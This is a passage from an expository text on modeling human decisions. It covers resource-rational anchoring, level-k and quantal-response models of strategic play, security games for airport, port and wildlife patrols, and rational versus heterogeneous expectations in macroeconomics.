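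In the resource-rational explanation, people adjust their first guess in steps and stop when the next step isn't worth the time. Suppose someone starts 32 units from their best possible estimate and each adjustment halves the gap. They lose one point for each unit of remaining error and three points for each adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the error penalty by 16, 8 and 4 points. The fourth would reduce it by only 2, so the person stops 4 units short, on the side of the anchor. If they lost five points per adjustment, they would stop 8 units short. If they lost three points per adjustment but two per unit of error, they would stop 2 units short.

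Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested these predictions in 2018 with two experiments that varied the penalties for slow answers and for wrong ones. People adjusted less when slowness was penalized more heavily and more when errors were, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. This is good evidence that people balance time against accuracy, but it doesn't explain why they would start from an arbitrary number, such as one on a wheel.

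In a 2022 study of planning by Frederick Callaway and colleagues, people chose a route past hidden rewards and could click to reveal them, which let the researchers see what each person considered and in what order. Common heuristics, such as always exploring the most promising route first, were nearly optimal in some versions of the task but not in others. People adapted their approach to each version, and their clicks were closer to the optimal strategy than to any single heuristic. Their clicks still differed systematically from that strategy, which the researchers thought might reflect mental limits missing from the model.

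### Explaining anything after the fact

In the anchoring example, a researcher who sees the behavior first can also always find a penalty per adjustment that makes it optimal. If a person stops 4 units short, a penalty between two and four points makes that the best choice. If they stop 8 units short, the penalty must be between four and eight points, and if they never adjust, it must be above sixteen.

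Critics had already made this complaint about Bayesian models, where the researcher can choose the priors. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment* (2011), argued that many such models were poorly constrained because they ignored evidence about mental processes and assumed things about the environment that nobody had measured. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such models "just-so stories", arguing that modelers could alter priors and utilities until the model fit, and that simpler theories usually predicted the data just as well. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a comment on Jones and Love, extends the criticism to any account that declares people's judgments optimal after the results are known.

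In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied that nobody held the position under attack. They said Bayesian researchers cared about mental processes, paid attention to the environment and compared rival models rigorously. That fairly describes good work in the field, but it doesn't tell a reader whether researchers chose a particular prior before or after seeing the data.

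Resource-rational analysis answers part of the criticism by requiring the modeler to say what operations the mind performs. It also gives the modeler more to adjust. Lieder and Griffiths note that an ordinary rational model can vary in its prior, data and utility function, while a resource-rational model can also vary in the available mental resources and their costs. They consider this an advantage in explaining, for example, why children think differently from adults. Ma and Woodford found that researchers had measured cost in very different ways, including by the amount of information processed and by the activity of neurons. Some models set a fixed limit on a resource, while others assign it a cost that rises with use, and the two kinds of model make different predictions about what happens when the environment changes.

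For example, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues challenged Lieder and Griffiths to explain an illusion with three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone say that it feels heavier than all three together. Lieder and Griffiths answered with a Bayesian model in which people estimate volume and density separately and multiply them. With suitable priors about typical volumes and densities, the model produces the illusion. The illusion is therefore compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but Lieder and Griffiths picked the priors to explain a result they already knew, so the fit is little evidence that people reason this way.

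Lieder and Griffiths's general defense is that resource rationality is a method for finding hypotheses, and that its successes show only that it is useful. They also say that researchers must base their assumed limits on evidence or test them. This works as a defense of the method, because a false assumption can still lead to good hypotheses, and later experiments can sort the good ones from the bad. But in making it, they give up the more exciting claim that people's biases are rational after all. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev complained that they sometimes made that claim anyway, as when they called people's ways of deciding "surprisingly resource-rational".

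### Fixing the cost in advance

As a remedy, Rahnev proposes that researchers set every number in the model before they look at the behavior they want to explain. He says very few papers do this.

In the anchoring experiments, the experimenters set a price on time, so they could predict which way people's answers would move, but they did not measure how unpleasant or tiring thinking was. Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera went further in 2009 with a model of people doing two quick tasks at nearly the same time. They set the model's mental limits from separate data, then worked out which strategy would earn the most under those limits, instead of choosing the strategy that best fit the results.

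Simple visual judgments allow a stricter test. Subjects watch moving dots, decide whether more are going left or right, and earn points for correct answers. The longer they watch, the more accurate they are, but the fewer rounds they finish. In 2006 Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather to earn points at the fastest rate. The pace and rewards of the task determine how many points a person loses by waiting, so the researcher doesn't need to guess how much people mind mental effort. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people in these experiments gather too much evidence before they answer. A modeler could still describe this behavior as optimal by assuming that people also enjoy being right, but would then need to measure how much they enjoy it.

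## Strategic reasoning: from equilibrium play to models of real opponents

In a game, as economists use the word, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, so players have to predict one another in a way that someone choosing between lotteries or deciding how long to think does not. The standard solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

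To reach an equilibrium, players must not only be rational but also predict each other correctly. A rational driver who wrongly expects everyone to keep left will still crash. In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) asked whether game theory was meant to describe people's actual choices, and found it remarkable that theorists had done so much work while largely ignoring the question.

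### Two thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested the theory on a game with an obvious equilibrium. Students in groups of 15 to 18 each wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won about $13. The average can't be above 100, so two thirds of it can't be above 66.7, and there is no point in choosing a higher number. If everyone sees this, the average can't be above 66.7, so there is no point in choosing a number above 44.4. Repeating the argument eliminates every number except 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

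None of the 67 students chose 0. Their average was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25. A student who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost, and their only mistake would have been assuming that everyone else had worked it out too.

Nagel explained the choices by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead, an idea now known as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on, so that a player at level $k$ chooses

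$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

This gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels above zero. Almost half of the students chose numbers near those for level 1 or level 2, and at most about a tenth went further. Level 2 was close to the best choice, so the way to win was to think one step further than the others rather than infinitely many steps.

Each group played three more rounds, and Nagel announced the results after each one. By the fourth round, the median choice was between 3 and 10 in every group. But the students had not begun to reason more deeply. When their reasoning is measured from the previous round's average instead of 50, level 2 was still the most common level in every round. This fits what we saw earlier, that the as-if defense works best for repeated tasks with quick feedback. The equilibrium was a bad prediction in the first round, before anyone had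 feedback.

Level-k reasoning predicts that first round better, but the modeler has to know where level-0 players start and how many people stop at each level. Calculating the equilibrium requires neither, because it follows from the rules of the game.

### Quantal response

Level-k players have wrong beliefs about the others but choose perfectly given those beliefs. Quantal response is a choice rule that allows mistakes in the choice itself. People choose better options more often, but not always. In its usual form, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

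$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of option $i$ and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options with utilities 5 and 4, the chance of picking the better one is

$$\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{e^{5\lambda} + e^{4\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda}}$$

| $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing 5 | Chance of choosing 4 |
|---|---|---|
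| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When $\lambda$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the person approaches the ideal agent. Larger mistakes are rarer than small ones. With $\lambda$ at 1, the person picks an option one point worse than the alternative 27% of the time, but an option three points worse only 5% of the time. AI researchers use the same rule to infer people's goals from their choices.

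In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used this rule to define a new kind of equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but correctly predict how often the others will make them. Level-k reasoning does not require players' predictions to be correct.

### Airport patrols

For most of game theory's history, a bad prediction about players had few consequences for the theorist. That changed in August 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains how it works. Police can't guard everything at once, and an attacker who watches them for long enough will learn any fixed pattern. The police had been alternating checkpoints, so one in use today would be closed tomorrow. ARMOR instead chooses at random, giving more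 valuable targets a higher chance of being guarded.

The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing. Pita and colleagues give a small example, with the leader's payoff listed first in each cell:

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

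If both move at once, the leader should play A, which gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead visibly commits to tossing a coin between A and B, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D. The follower therefore plays D, and the leader averages 3.5.

The leader can do slightly better by playing A two thirds of the time, but the method becomes fragile here because C and D are then worth exactly the same to the follower. The leader averages 3.67 if the follower plays D, but only 1.67 if the follower plays C. The usual algorithm assumes that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. This assumption is harmless with a perfect follower, because the leader can make D strictly better by playing A slightly less often. A human follower might not notice such a small difference and could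 easily choose C, which would leave the leader with less than the 2 points that always playing A guarantees.

Pita and colleagues designed ARMOR's schedule on the assumption that each type of attacker would maximize its reward. In their calculations, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal probabilities, but those calculations assumed the same perfectly rational attackers. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people with weapons in their cars, but there was no controlled comparison to show whether the schedule was responsible.

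### When a perfect opponent is the worst case

In zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, planning for a perfect opponent is the cautious choice because a weaker opponent should be easier to beat.

Suppose one guard has to protect two gates. An attack costs the defender 3 points at the large gate or 1 point at the small one if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The best plan against a perfect attacker puts the guard at the large gate three quarters of the time. An attack then costs an average of

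$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 = 0.75 \quad \text{or} \quad \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = 0.75$$

so the defender never loses more than 0.75 on average, whoever attacks. This may be more than necessary. If 90% of attackers went for the large gate out of habit, guarding it all the time would reduce the average loss to 0.1. But if they noticed and switched to the small gate, the loss would rise to 1.

The guarantee holds only when the two sides have exactly opposite interests. Pita and colleagues modeled the airport as a non-zero-sum game, because an attacker may gain from the publicity even if caught. In such games, an opponent's mistake can hurt both sides, as when the follower plays C in the example above. A planner who wants a guarantee can use a maximin strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. But this strategy ignores everything the planner knows about what the opponent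 wants.

### Testing the plans on people

*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) replaced the perfect attacker with two more realistic ones, one following prospect theory and the other the quantal response rule. Yang and colleagues (2013) then ran a larger test. Subjects recruited online played an attacker facing eight gates and three guards. For each gate, they saw the probability that it was guarded, what they would win if it wasn't and what they would lose if it was. They earned a cent a point, and at least 80 people played each game.

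One of these games shows clearly what went wrong with the plan for a perfect attacker. That plan made all eight gates almost equally attractive, so a small error in judgment could lead an attacker to any of them. The averages for two of the gates were

$$\text{Gate 6, attacker:} \quad 0.59 \times (-2) + 0.41 \times 7 \approx 1.7$$

$$\text{Gate 6, defender:} \quad 0.59 \times 8 + 0.41 \times (-5) \approx 2.7$$

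$$\text{Gate 8, attacker:} \quad 0.07 \times (-3) + 0.93 \times 2 \approx 1.7$$

$$\text{Gate 8, defender:} \quad 0.07 \times 9 + 0.93 \times (-5) \approx -4.0$$

The algorithm assumed that attackers would choose gate 6, the best one for the defender. Only 23% did, while 36% chose gate 8, which almost never had a guard. Combining the subjects' choices with the defender's average at each gate gives these results:

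| Plan | Chance of a guard at gate 8 | Subjects who attacked gate 8 | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfect attacker | 7% | 36% | −1.6 |
| Maximin | 32% | 0% | −0.6 |
| For a quantal-response attacker ($\lambda$ = 0.76) | 18% | 6% | +0.2 |

The plan for a perfect attacker did worst of the three, four points below what the algorithm predicted. Yang and colleagues tested seven sets of payoffs, and the quantal-response plans did significantly better than maximin in all of them and better than the perfect-attacker plan in six.

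With the usual parameters, the prospect-theory attacker predicted the wrong gate for 71% of choices, compared with 67% for the perfect attacker. Its preferences are more realistic, but it still always picks the gate it values most. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that might pick any gate nearly as good as its favorite. Plans based on this version did about as well as the quantal-response plans in three of the seven sets. In these games, allowing for mistakes mattered more than getting the attacker's attitude to risk right.

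Quantal response predicted much more accurately how the whole group would divide among the gates, which is what a defender facing an unknown attacker needs to know. It was no better at guessing a single person's choice. Its most likely gate is always the one with the highest expected value, so it also missed 67% of the time.

The US Coast Guard started using a quantal-response model of attackers in April 2011 to schedule patrols in the Port of Boston. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) wrote that they believed this was the model's first use in real security work. For simplicity, they treated the port as a zero-sum game. In such a game, a plan made for a perfect attacker is guaranteed to be safe only if the payoffs are right and the patrols go as scheduled. The quantal-response plan held up better in simulations with errors in the payoffs, in what attackers observed and in how crews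 carried out the patrols.

Errors of that last kind are common. The same research group scheduled ticket inspections on Los Angeles trains, but late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *AI for Social Impact*). The researchers rewrote the scheduling program to allow for interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers caught significantly more fare evaders with the new program than with the usual schedule.

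### A defense without a prediction

To use quantal response, a defender needs a value for $\lambda$, and there is little data on terrorists from which to estimate one. In 2012 Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that avoids predicting mistakes and limits the damage they can do. If the attacker chooses something other than his best option, the defender's loss can be at most $\beta$ times his:

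$$U_d(\text{best}) - U_d(i) \le \beta \left[ U_a(\text{best}) - U_a(i) \right]$$

where $U_d$ and $U_a$ are the average payoffs of the defender and the attacker, "best" is the attacker's best target and $i$ is any other. With $\beta$ at 1, a mistake that costs the attacker half a point can cost the defender no more than half a point. The perfect-attacker plan in the eight-gate game badly breaks this rule, because choosing gate 8 over gate 6 costs the attacker almost nothing and the defender nearly seven points. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large $\beta$ gives the plan for a perfect attacker.

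Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response on 100 new sets of payoffs and the four from earlier work. They recruited 363 people, who played 8,823 games in total, and paid each person $1.50 plus 15 cents per point earned in a sample of their games. On the new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. The players' choices were inconsistent with quantal response's predictions in 83 of the 100.

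Pita and colleagues also tested whether MATCH had won only because $\lambda$ was wrong. They took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, re-estimated $\lambda$ for each from the data they now had, and tested both methods on 41 people. MATCH still won eight, and the other seven were too close to call. Because all 15 came from MATCH's earlier wins, this probably overstates its general advantage. But quantal response didn't win any of them, even with the advantage of a $\lambda$ fitted to the same payoffs. The estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value from one game was a poor guide to the next.

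### What attackers respond to

It now seemed that defenders might do better without any model of human choice. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suspected that the problem was how the existing model defined utility. Quantal response adds noise to expected value, but people may not use expected value at all when choosing which gate to attack.

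In a fuller paper that year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but replaced expected value with a subjective utility, a weighted sum of what the attacker sees:

$$\hat{U}_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the chance of a guard at gate $i$, $R_i$ is the reward for a successful attack and $P_i$ is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. The formula doesn't multiply probabilities by payoffs, so it makes no sense as a theory of rational choice, but it is more plausible as a description of a quick judgment. Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for $x_i$, 0.37 for $R_i$ and 0.15 for $P_i$ from the choices of 33 people. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore deters people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

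The new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51% of the 100 sets of payoffs from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The model helps explain why many people attacked gate 8, which offered a small reward but rarely had a guard. Under the perfect-attacker plan, the weights predict that 46% of people would attack gate 8, and 36% did. But they predict only 2% for gate 6, which 23% attacked.

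Nguyen and colleagues then compared plans based on this model with MATCH. They ran experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games in all. The subjective-utility plan did significantly better than MATCH on 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and worse on one. This clearly favored modeling the opponent, but the comparison was a little unfair to MATCH, which still measured the attacker's losses by expected value. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the subjective utility and used the new model to choose $\beta$, the score was five to three. Most of the improvement evidently came from knowing what attackers respond to, which a defender could use with either method.

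People playing online for small sums may not behave like terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts were somewhat closer to perfect rationality, with an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers. Even so, the subjective-utility plan, with weights learned from ordinary people, did better against them than the perfect-attacker plan in all 22 sets, and significantly better in 19. Its lead over MATCH shrank to six wins and three losses.

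This is good evidence that expertise alone does not produce a perfect attacker, but weaker evidence about someone who spends months planning a single attack. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) suggested that perfect rationality may be a fair assumption for terrorists, who have the time and motivation to plan carefully, but not for thieves looking for an opportunity. It compared ten models on a game in which people collected rewards at train stations while avoiding patrols. Subjective utility again did better than ordinary quantal response, and adding a curve for how people weigh probabilities improved it further. But the curve bent the opposite way from the one in prospect theory, so a defender who had taken the curve from lottery experiments would have corrected in the wrong direction.

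The weights also changed with the size of the game. In a game with 24 gates and nine guards, the subjective-utility plan with the old weights beat MATCH eight times and lost three times. After Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it won 11 times and lost once. A more realistic model of the opponent is worth having, but unlike a model that assumes perfect rationality, it needs new data when the setting changes.

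### From terrorists to poachers

Terrorist attacks are too rare to provide much data, but there is much more on poaching. Rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they find them. At one point only 60 rangers were patrolling the park's nearly 4,000 square kilometers, so where they went mattered a great deal.

The researchers behind the airport patrols also built PAWS, a system for park rangers. Perrault and colleagues say that early versions modeled poachers the same way the security games modeled attackers. The program divided a park into squares one kilometer wide, and a poacher's utility for each square was a weighted sum of features such as animal density, slope and earlier patrols. This model was only partly successful on real data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers had found poaching in very few squares,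 and they might have missed snares in the others. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes data in which squares without recorded poaching outnumber the others by up to 200 to one.

Later versions replaced the utility function with machine learning. A 2018 version trained a separate classifier for each level of patrol effort and combined their predictions. This helps account for snares that patrols missed, because finding nothing after a long search is better evidence that no snares are there than finding nothing after a short one. These models predict more accurately, but they no longer give a readable account of what poachers want.

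Rangers tested these predictions in a trial by patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth that the model rated as high risk but that they had seldom visited. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. In another trial, which covered 27 areas over eight months, they found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) lists further field tests in Cambodia, Malaysia and China.

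These trials are a much better test of the system than airport arrests, because the researchers made their predictions before the rangers went out. They show that the model can find snares, which is easier than showing that patrols reduce poaching. Poachers may move once rangers start visiting their usual places, and a model trained on past patrols is least reliable for patrols unlike any in its data. PAWS therefore still plans patrols with a game-theoretic model and uses machine learning only to predict where poachers will go.

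## Expectations in macroeconomics: from one rational household to many different ones

A wheat farmer has to predict what other people will do, even with no particular opponent to outguess. The farmer's income depends on the price at harvest, which depends on how much other farmers planted, and they planted according to the price they expected. Any model of such a market needs an assumption about these expectations. The standard one in macroeconomics is rational expectations, under which people's forecasts match the model's predictions.

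### Muth's market

John Muth proposed the assumption in 1961, using a crop that takes one season to grow and can't be stored. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, writes Muth's market as

$$D_t = -\beta p_t, \qquad S_t = \gamma p_t^e + u_t, \qquad D_t = S_t$$

where $D_t$ is demand, $S_t$ is supply, $p_t$ is the price, $p_t^e$ is the price farmers expected when they planted, and $u_t$ is the effect of the weather. All of these are deviations from normal, so a price of 10 means 10 above normal. Setting demand equal to supply gives

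$$p_t = -\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,p_t^e - \frac{1}{\beta}\,u_t$$

Let $\beta$ be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. Bad weather cuts one harvest by 10, which raises the price to 10 above normal. The weather is normal from then on. If farmers expect last season's price to continue, they grow 9 more than normal, and the price must fall to 9 below normal for buyers to take it all. The low price then leads farmers to plant too little.

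| Season | Price if farmers expect last season's price | Price under rational expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad harvest) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0 |

Farmers who expect last season's price are wrong in the opposite direction every season. Anyone who noticed could make money by planting more when the others plant less. Farmers with rational expectations know the equations and expect the price that will come true if everyone expects it. With normal weather, this means

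$$p^e = -0.9\,p^e$$

which is true only if $p^e$ is zero. The price therefore returns to normal after one season. New bad harvests would still raise it, but farmers would no longer make the same mistake repeatedly.

Muth claimed only that business owners' forecasts tend to center on the theory's prediction. He did not claim that the owners solve such equations, forecast perfectly or all expect the same thing. This is an as-if argument like Friedman's, and its main justification is similar, since people who make predictable mistakes lose money.

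Ten years later Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott extended the idea to whole probability distributions and to firms planning their investments over many years. Economists no longer had to measure what people expected, because the model supplied the expectations. In 1980 Lucas described economists' task as writing a computer program that takes in policy rules and produces statistics about the economy that would result.

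### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomic models of the 1960s consisted largely of equations fitted to past behavior, such as how much of each extra dollar of income people spent. Suppose most past changes in income were permanent raises, and people spent nearly all the extra money. An economist relying on this pattern would predict that a one-time tax rebate of $1,000 would raise spending by nearly $1,000. But people who know the rebate won't be repeated may spread it over ten years and spend about $100 in the first. The fitted rule was accurate under the old policy because it reflected what people expected at the time.

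Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. The Uneasy Money blog post *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* recounts how he and Thomas Sargent used it two years later to argue that Keynesian models were an unreliable basis for policy.

The proposed remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, then recalculate their best choices under the new policy. Economists can't do this with a rule of thumb fitted to past data, because they don't know how people would revise it. So the critique gave them a reason to use optimizing agents even if they doubted that people optimize. But the remedy works only if the model describes people's goals correctly and those goals stay the same when policy changes.

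### One household for everyone

Most early models of this kind had a single household that stood for everybody, which made them much easier to solve. If markets work perfectly, the outcome is also the best plan for that household. The economist can therefore look for the best plan and ignore prices and anyone's expectations about them.

A group of consistent people may not behave like one consistent person. Suppose Ann and Bob have $8 each. Ann always buys four coffees first and spends the rest on tea, while Bob always buys four teas first and spends the rest on coffee.

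| | Tea $2, coffee $1 | Tea $1, coffee $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 teas, 4 coffees | 0 teas, 4 coffees |
| Bob | 4 teas, 0 coffees | 4 teas, 2 coffees |
| Together | 6 teas, 4 coffees | 4 teas, 6 coffees |

Together they buy more tea when tea costs more than coffee. At the first set of prices they spend $16 on six teas and four coffees, although four teas and six coffees would have cost only $14. At the second set they buy four teas and six coffees, although the first basket would now cost only $14. A single shopper who did this would have to prefer each basket to the other.

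In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even if every individual is perfectly rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. Modeling everyone as one representative household is safe if they would all spend an extra dollar in the same way, but people spend it differently.

In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman gave an example in which the representative agent disagrees with every person it represents, so a policy chosen to please it could please none of them. He thought the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". A model built on one may not even avoid the Lucas critique. In 2011 Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of many different households and fitted a one-household model to its totals. The estimates did not match the true values, and the researchers warned that such estimates may shift when policy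 changes.

### Krusell and Smith's shortcut

In the 1990s economists began to solve models in which households differ in income and wealth and the whole economy goes through booms and recessions. In these heterogeneous-agent models, every household still optimizes, but some have bad luck with their earnings and can't fully insure against it. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a way to solve one of them without tracking everybody's wealth in each household's forecasts. Their households predict the economy's future from average wealth alone:

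$$\ln \bar{k}_{t+1} = a + b \ln \bar{k}_t$$

where $\bar{k}_t$ is average wealth and $a$ and $b$ take different values in booms and recessions. The method has four steps:

1. Guess $a$ and $b$.
2. Work out the best choices for households that believe the equation.
3. Simulate the economy with those households.
4. Fit the equation to the simulated data, and repeat from step 2 until $a$ and $b$ stop changing.

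In Krusell and Smith's model, the final equation predicted average wealth almost perfectly. The households that owned most of the wealth saved nearly the same share of an extra dollar, so total saving hardly depended on which of them had it.

### What changed for policy

Differences between households matter more when some have almost no savings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of a government handing out money. Households close to their borrowing limit spend much of it, while wealthy ones save most of it.

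For monetary policy, this changed the explanation of how an interest rate cut raises spending more than it changed the estimated size of the effect. Moll (2024) explains in *Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that in a one-household model, a cut works almost entirely by making saving less attractive. In models with many households, a large group lives from paycheck to paycheck and barely responds to interest rates. Those households spend more once the cut has raised employment and wages, and this indirect effect is larger than the direct one. The newer models also predict that a rate cut helps some households and hurts others. James Cloyne, Clodomiro Ferreira and Paolo Surico found in British and American data that people with mortgages spend noticeably more after a cut, while people who own their homes outright hardly respond.

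The predicted effect of fiscal policy also changed in size. If the government borrows to pay for a rebate, a single rational household expects higher taxes later and saves the whole rebate, so the policy does nothing. With many different households, some spend the money, which raises other people's incomes and therefore tax revenue. If a $100 rebate raises total income by $200 and taxes take 30% of the increase, the government gets $60 back. Moll (2026), in *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, cites a calculation by George-Marios Angeletos, Chen Lian and Christian Wolf that 40–95% of the cost of a stimulus comes back in this way. Those figures come from a model, not from measurements. A 2025 review by Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub also concluded that debt-financed stimulus is much more powerful in the newer models, but it found little difference in the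 total effect of monetary policy or tax-financed spending.

Davide Debortoli and Jordi Galí objected that a model with two kinds of household can produce nearly the same totals. One group, perhaps 30% of people, spends everything it gets, and the rest plan far ahead. Moll admits that his side had no very good reply until recently. It now argues that the planners are still unrealistic. If they discount the future by 1% a quarter, they spend 1% of a windfall in the first quarter and the same amount every quarter after that. Largely because of them, the government in the two-group model recovers none of the cost of a stimulus. So two groups can be enough for some questions, but probably not for predicting the effects of government borrowing.

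### Moll's argument

All of these models usually keep rational expectations. Moll argues that with many households this assumption has become both unbelievable and unworkable:

1. Households care about wages and interest rates, not about how much money strangers have.
2. Wages and interest rates depend on how much everyone works and saves. Rich and poor households work and save differently, so prices depend on the whole distribution of income and wealth.
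3. A household with rational expectations knows this, so it forecasts interest rates by forecasting the distribution.
4. To do so, it has to know how every other household will behave in every situation.
5. Economists with the best algorithms and computers struggle with this problem, so ordinary people are not solving it when they take out a mortgage.

In a one-household model, the interest rate depends on two numbers, total capital $k_t$ and productivity $z_t$. With many households, the distribution $G_t$ replaces total capital:

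$$r_t = r^*(k_t, z_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad r_t = r^*(G_t, z_t)$$

A household can't predict future interest rates from today's rate alone, because different distributions of wealth can produce the same rate today and different rates tomorrow. Suppose people keep half of any wealth above $50,000 for next year and spend the rest. If two people have $100,000 each, they keep $50,000 between them. If one has $200,000 and the other has nothing, they keep $75,000. Total wealth this year is the same in both cases, and so is an interest rate that depends only on the total, but next year the total and the rate will both differ.

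A computer can approximate the distribution with a histogram of, say, 100,000 numbers, but the household then needs a plan for every possible histogram. Even a histogram of ten numbers, each with ten possible values, would give ten billion cases. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation". Once the computer knows what each household will do, it can easily track how the distribution changes. The difficulty arises only because the model requires households to forecast the distribution.

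Economists can avoid the problem by assuming that shocks to the economy are small enough for a straight-line approximation. Most of the recent work on policy does this. But the approximation is least reliable in a financial crisis, which is one of the main things Moll wants to study.

The last step is the weakest, because Muth never said that people do the calculation, and a good billiard player plays well without doing one. But billiard players see where each ball goes, while most people live through only a few financial crises. Moll's practical complaint also holds however people make their forecasts. Lucas and his colleagues valued rational expectations because the assumption made models easy to compute, but it now makes the most realistic ones very hard to compute.

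### Three criteria for a replacement

Moll would have households forecast prices directly. He keeps the assumptions that they make the best choices given their forecasts and that markets clear, meaning that prices adjust until supply equals demand. The difficulty is choosing the forecasts, since Sargent warned that there is "an infinite number of ways to be wrong". Moll proposes three criteria:

- The new assumption must make the model easier to solve.
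- It must fit the evidence on what people expect.
- Expectations must respond to what happens in the model. They should come close to actual prices in stable times, and they should change when policy changes, as the Lucas critique requires.

The first criterion rules out several popular behavioral models. In Xavier Gabaix's model, for example, people expect prices to move away from normal by only a fraction, say 80%, of what the rational forecast implies, so the modeler has to find the rational forecast first. Rabin's portable extensions have the same problem, because they contain the standard model as a special case. Including the standard model was an advantage when economists could solve it easily.

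Surveys could supply the forecasts instead. They show that people disagree widely about the future, whereas in the usual rational model everyone has the same beliefs. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) puts measured errors in average survey forecasts into models with many households, while assuming that people judge the risks to their own incomes correctly. But survey answers are noisy. People who have no idea tend to give probabilities near 50%, so they seem to expect high inflation if asked whether it will exceed 10% and low inflation if asked whether it will exceed zero. The answers also reflect current policy. Economists can ask what people would expect under a different policy, but they would need a new survey for every proposal.

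Another candidate is learning from past prices. Suppose the farmers in Muth's market expect the next price to be the average of all prices since the bad harvest. The price then goes from 10 to −9, −0.45, −0.17 and −0.09. After a few seasons they forecast almost as well as if they knew the equations. In a more complicated economy, learning may be slow or never settle down. This may help explain booms and busts. Margaret Jacobson has used a model of people learning about house prices to study the American housing boom of the 2000s.

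Moll also suggests simple forecasting rules and reinforcement learning, an AI method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues, including Moll, developed a version of reinforcement learning in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025). The households in their model understand their own budgets but not how prices move, and they base their decisions only on current prices and their own circumstances. A computer repeatedly simulates the economy and adjusts the households' saving rule to raise their average lifetime utility.

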